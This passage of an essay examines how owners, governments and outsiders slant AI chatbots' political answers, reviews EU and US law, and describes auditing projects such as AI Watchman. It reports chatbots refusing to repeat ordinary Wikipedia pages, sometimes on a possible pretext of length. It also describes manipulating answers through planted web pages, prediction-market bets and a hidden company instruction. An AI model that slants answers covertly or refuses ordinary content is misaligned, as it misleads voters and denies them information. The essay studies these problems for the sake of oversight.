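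| 11 July | Told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | That there are two genders, three days after it had written that there could be infinitely many |

xAI said that the changes in February and May were unauthorised. If so, a single employee could alter the political answers of a system with a huge audience, which is hardly more reassuring than a decision by the owner. Musk was open about his own part in other changes. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of his.

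*The New York Times* measured the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts xAI had used. By 11 July, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Changing a prompt can therefore shift a model's politics quickly but not precisely. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions, so the prompt probably caused much of the slant.

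Later that month, xAI had to correct a less obvious kind of influence. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI instructed the model to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the beliefs of Musk or the company.

### Governments and people who write for chatbots

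A government can change an AI adviser's answers by regulating it or by being a large customer. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that Chinese law requires AI companies to produce content that reflects "core socialist values". When they asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

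Political pressure may also work without a law. In February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, OpenAI announced that its moderation policies would prioritize "intellectual freedom". The timing suggests that political pressure may have played a part, but OpenAI might have made the same change under another president.

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without access to the company that makes it. Campaigns can write web pages for chatbots to repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get into it. Chatbots also tend to cite prediction markets. Tim Chambers, whose firm ran the pre-election chatbot tests, pointed out that people can manipulate these markets, so a wealthy supporter could place large bets on a candidate and change what a chatbot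 tells voters about who is winning.

In the town, a shopkeepers' association could publish 20 accurate pages about the six places where trade fell after a street closure. If nobody writes about the other 14 places, an AI that searches the web may give a lopsided answer, even though neither the company nor the council did anything to cause it.

### European law

To compare the legal instruments, suppose the company behind the town's AI quietly instructs it not to mention the six towns where trade fell. Who could find out, and who could make the company stop?

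Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers companies that sell or use AI systems with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

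Hiding the six towns might count as a deceptive technique under Article 5. But a regulator would have to discover the instruction, show that it changed people's decisions, and argue that a closed main street is a significant harm. The last step looks very hard. Applying Article 5 to a slant that nobody intended would be harder still, even if the slant changed more votes. The article is better suited to an AI that tricks someone out of her savings than to one that shifts a town's opinion by a few points.

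The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and doesn't require proof that anyone was manipulated. ChatGPT's search feature had far more users than that, but lawyers disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that such a service is a search engine, because the law should classify services by what they do for their users.

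On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights and public security, among other things. The Commission can investigate how the service works. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of annual global turnover.

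It is still unsettled how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, while most people know ChatGPT as a chat window that doesn't necessarily search the web. The rules clearly apply if ChatGPT searches before telling a resident about trade. If it answers from its training alone, they may apply only if the Commission treats the chat function as a "related system", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for doing.

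The Digital Services Act is the more useful of the two laws for checking the hidden instruction. OpenAI would have to submit to independent audits, and investigators could ask to see how ChatGPT selects its sources. But the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, which may leave out a small town's referendum. The designation also covers only ChatGPT, so a competitor with fewer European users could use the same instruction without facing these duties.

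### The American order on "woke AI"

American policy works through government purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance that December.

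Under the guidance's first principle, models should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete, according to Government Executive (2025). GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the second principle as a ban on intentionally building in political judgments unless users explicitly ask for them.

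OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the unbiased AI principles in every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, in existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, they must also give staff a way to report answers that break the rules, and they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a problem. The guidance expires in December 2027. Agencies have begun to apply it. DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), for example, sets mandatory procedures for the Department of Energy.

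In practice, the guidance relies heavily on sellers disclosing information about their models, which could be useful under any administration. The dispute is over the two principles. In August 2026, four groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and EPIC, asked the government's purchasing agency to remove the principles from its draft contract terms, arguing that they were ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). A seller can't easily tell in advance whether an official will consider an answer about racism or climate policy neutral.

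None of this gives the town's residents any rights, because they use the public version of the AI, not one that a federal agency has bought. The order could still affect the answers they get, because a company that trains a model to satisfy federal buyers may prefer not to maintain a second one for everybody else. Residents would then get answers based on a definition of neutrality that the White House wrote for its own staff. State law offers little else so far. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found proposed laws on election misinformation from chatbots but none that a state had enacted.

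### A Dutch warning and the companies' safety frameworks

Regulators can also address users directly. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the user's views. They rarely ranked smaller parties first, even for users whose answers matched those parties' positions.

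Unlike most lawsuits, a warning can reach voters before an election. The Dutch warning did not require the companies to do anything, though the authority urged them to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. The authority also based its test on explicit requests for a party to vote for, and people who ask a chatbot whether a housing policy works may not think a warning about voting advice applies to them.

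AI companies have their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will add if a model passes a threshold. Whether these frameworks cover persuasion has varied by company and over time. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its October 2024 policy but made no commitment, because it thought persuasion was not yet well enough understood.

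Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A small slant in millions of ordinary answers might never cross it. The frameworks also treat persuasion mainly as something a user might misuse, but the company itself is responsible for the hidden instruction. A company can also rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did.

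The EU has tried to make this category more stable. Metaxa and Engler note that companies that sign its code of practice for developers of large models must reduce the potential for harmful manipulation, which could include slanted political answers. But signing is voluntary, and the word "harmful" leaves open the same question as Article 5.

### Why a single audit is not enough

All of these instruments depend on somebody noticing that the answers have changed. An audit sends controlled questions to an AI and analyses the replies, usually at one point in time. Metaxa and Engler give four reasons why this isn't enough. Models change, sometimes without an announcement. Their answers often vanish when the user closes the page, and nobody can find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. Companies embed the same model in different products with different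 filters. The products increasingly adapt to the information they have about each user.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how the last problem can hide a change. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users differed only in their politics, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked about abortion or another topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (strongly against legal abortion) to 10 (strongly for it).

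He also compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using a single model to score both. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, so it largely agreed with each group. Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users but still leaned toward conservative users' views, averaging 0.83 with the most strongly conservative. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so an auditor who looked only at those averages would have seen almost no change.

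Both versions refused most of the questions, so some of the averages are based on few answers. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change. Nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available, and he has a record only because he had saved his conversations.

The wording of test questions also affects what an audit finds. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares test prompts built from a template with prompts written by a language model. On neutral requests, the templated prompts drew answers about seven times as far from neutral, from both Grok 4.3 and a small GPT-5.4 model. Two auditors could therefore report very different slants for the same system on the same day. This matters less to someone who asks identical questions every week, because the effect of the wording stays roughly constant and changes in the answers are still noticeable.

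Such a record also has to allow for chance. Suppose the town's AI normally mentions the six towns in nine answers out of ten. If a resident asks once in March and once in April, the April answer has a 10% chance of leaving them out even if nothing has changed. If she asks twenty times each month and the count falls from 18 to 6, a drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

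### How AI Watchman works

Dai and colleagues describe AI Watchman, a project that tries to keep such a record, though it tracks refusals rather than opinions. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's work and added 20 that are heavily censored in China. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and kept their text fixed so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

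1. Every two weeks, software sends each page to the models with the words "repeat after me". It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the last in both English and Chinese.
2. It searches the replies for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat" and counts these as refusals.
3. If a GPT model objects to the length of a page, the software tries again with a shorter version.
4. A public website shows the refusal rate for every topic over time, with links to the replies.

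Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a model that refuses to repeat one of its pages is probably reacting to the page's subject. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics censored in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

Dai and colleagues take the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. Much of it seems to come from complaints about length, which accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates are

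3.9% × 0.302 ≈ 1.2% and 1.2% × 0.948 ≈ 1.1%,

which is almost no difference. Length may sometimes have been an excuse, since GPT-4.1 gave it for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated over 380 longer pages. GPT-5 also makes more use of summaries and partial replies, which the system doesn't count as refusals.

### Two sudden changes

The most interesting results were changes OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during ceasefire negotiations in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. The project has only about ten pages per topic, so the jump may represent about four pages.

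In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% because it began refusing two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous medical details. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30% a few days later.

Dai and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, so a single request for that page would miss the problem one time in four, and GPT-4.1 had in fact repeated the page in the regular run.

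The repeated tests make it likely that GPT-4.1 had become more restrictive about abortion, but they can't show why. OpenAI might have reacted to the Texas bill, adjusted a filter for medical advice, or changed something unrelated. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's rate returned to normal a week later, which would fit either a temporary policy or a corrected mistake.

AI Watchman also can't show what an ordinary user would have read. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia page, and a model that refuses to do so may still answer a question about abortion law. AI Watchman would miss the instruction to hide the six towns altogether, because the AI would go on answering. Auditors have begun to develop methods for detecting changes of that kind. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a way to detect ideological steering from a model's answers. The researchers tested it by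 rewriting Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method seemed to work, though they tried only one such rewrite of that prompt.

Cost limits all of this work. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their tests weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. If they repeated each request fifteen to twenty-five times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, the bill would be roughly

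15 × $11,180 ≈ $168,000 to 25 × $14,300 ≈ $358,000

for two companies' models in two languages. Metaxa helped to create AI Watchman and so has an interest in seeing such work funded, but the sum is small compared with what governments spend on other statistics. A town could watch its own issues for much less. Fifty local questions, asked twenty times a month, would probably cost it a few dollars each time.

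### Duties that could come with influence

A change log would require a company to give reasons for new instructions, as a mayor does for her decisions. xAI tried part of this after the "white genocide" episode. In a statement in IT-Online, it promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public review every change. Publication probably made it easier for the *Times* to recreate older versions of Grok, but it didn't prevent the July changes less than two months later.

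A log of prompts is also incomplete. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The company may have retrained the model or used some other control. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods as well.

A better log would cover every update to the model and its filters, with test results from before and after. Timoneda suggests reporting how many users a system answers on a topic, how much users' politics affect whether it answers and what position it takes, and what its refusals convey. Companies could also keep retired models available to researchers, so that the next comparison doesn't depend on one person's saved files.

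Access to data would let outsiders study what people read. From January, the Digital Services Act will allow approved researchers to request internal data from OpenAI to study risks such as those to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface, though this may yield little, since most conversations are private. The internal data could show how often people asked about a referendum and which sources the answers cited, ideally as totals that don't expose anyone's questions.

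The United States has no such right of access. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect researchers who audit AI systems from lawsuits, because some social media companies have sued people who studied them. They also doubt that companies will keep sharing data voluntarily, given how often social media companies changed the terms on which they shared it.

Several independent advisers would limit both correlated error and the power of any one company. Suppose two AIs each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. A resident who asks both will see them disagree in 90% of the cases where the first one is wrong, so she will know to look further in those cases. But AIs from companies with separate owners can still repeat claims from the same shopkeepers' association. If half of the first AI's mistakes come from web pages that the second also relies on, comparing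 their answers can expose at most half of the first AI's mistakes.

Scheduled reviews would give an AI adviser something like a term of office. Every two years, the council could publish what its AI had told it on important questions, compare forecasts with results, hear objections and vote on whether to keep using it. This works for an AI the council has chosen, but nobody can hold a similar vote on the apps residents use at home. The town could still publish its monthly record of those apps' answers.

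People could also make some decisions without AI advice. Suppose ten of the 100 towns in the earlier example decide without the AI that the others follow, and their voters, judging independently, reach the right answer 98% of the time. When the AI is wrong, nearly all ten will choose differently from the other 90, and somebody will probably ask why. However, those ten towns may make worse decisions if their voters are poorly informed without the AI.

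No town can stop its residents from opening an AI app before a referendum, so it is more realistic to start by checking the AI's influence on officials and small panels. For example, a council could ask its traffic officer to write down her own recommendation before she consults the AI. This would preserve her independent opinion and show how often the AI changed her mind.

### Is the state the greater danger?

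Oversight of an adviser's opinions could do more harm than the influence it is meant to check. A company that slants its AI affects its own users, who can leave for a competitor, but a government can impose the same slant on every company at once. DeepSeek's reply about Taiwan shows what can happen when the law defines acceptable content. The American order is far milder, but it also lets officials of one administration judge what counts as neutral, and the next administration could keep the system and change the definition. Metaxa and Engler, who want more public oversight, call the order misguided and harmful. They also mention a prediction by Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, that some laws will stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive health care.

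Companies may also censor more than a law requires. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused to repeat a Wikipedia page about the aftermath of the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, on the grounds that it could be defamatory. A cautious company facing fines of several percent of its global turnover might stop its AI from discussing a subject altogether.

Defenders of oversight can reply that rules about process are different from rules about opinions. A law can require a company to publish its models' instructions, keep old models and give researchers access without dictating what the company says about abortion or street closures. Such rules also expose pressure from governments. AI Watchman made DeepSeek's refusals visible in the same way as OpenAI's. Leaving companies alone wouldn't keep the state out, because governments already influence them as customers and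 can do so in private.

The reply is convincing for change logs and research access, but less so for the Digital Services Act's duty to reduce risks to elections. Somebody has to decide what counts as a risk, and a regulator that can impose large fines may get its way with an informal request. One safeguard would be to record those requests in the change log. If an official in Texas or Brussels had asked OpenAI to restrict answers about abortion, the log would contain the request, its date and the company's response, and researchers would no longer have to guess from a week of news.
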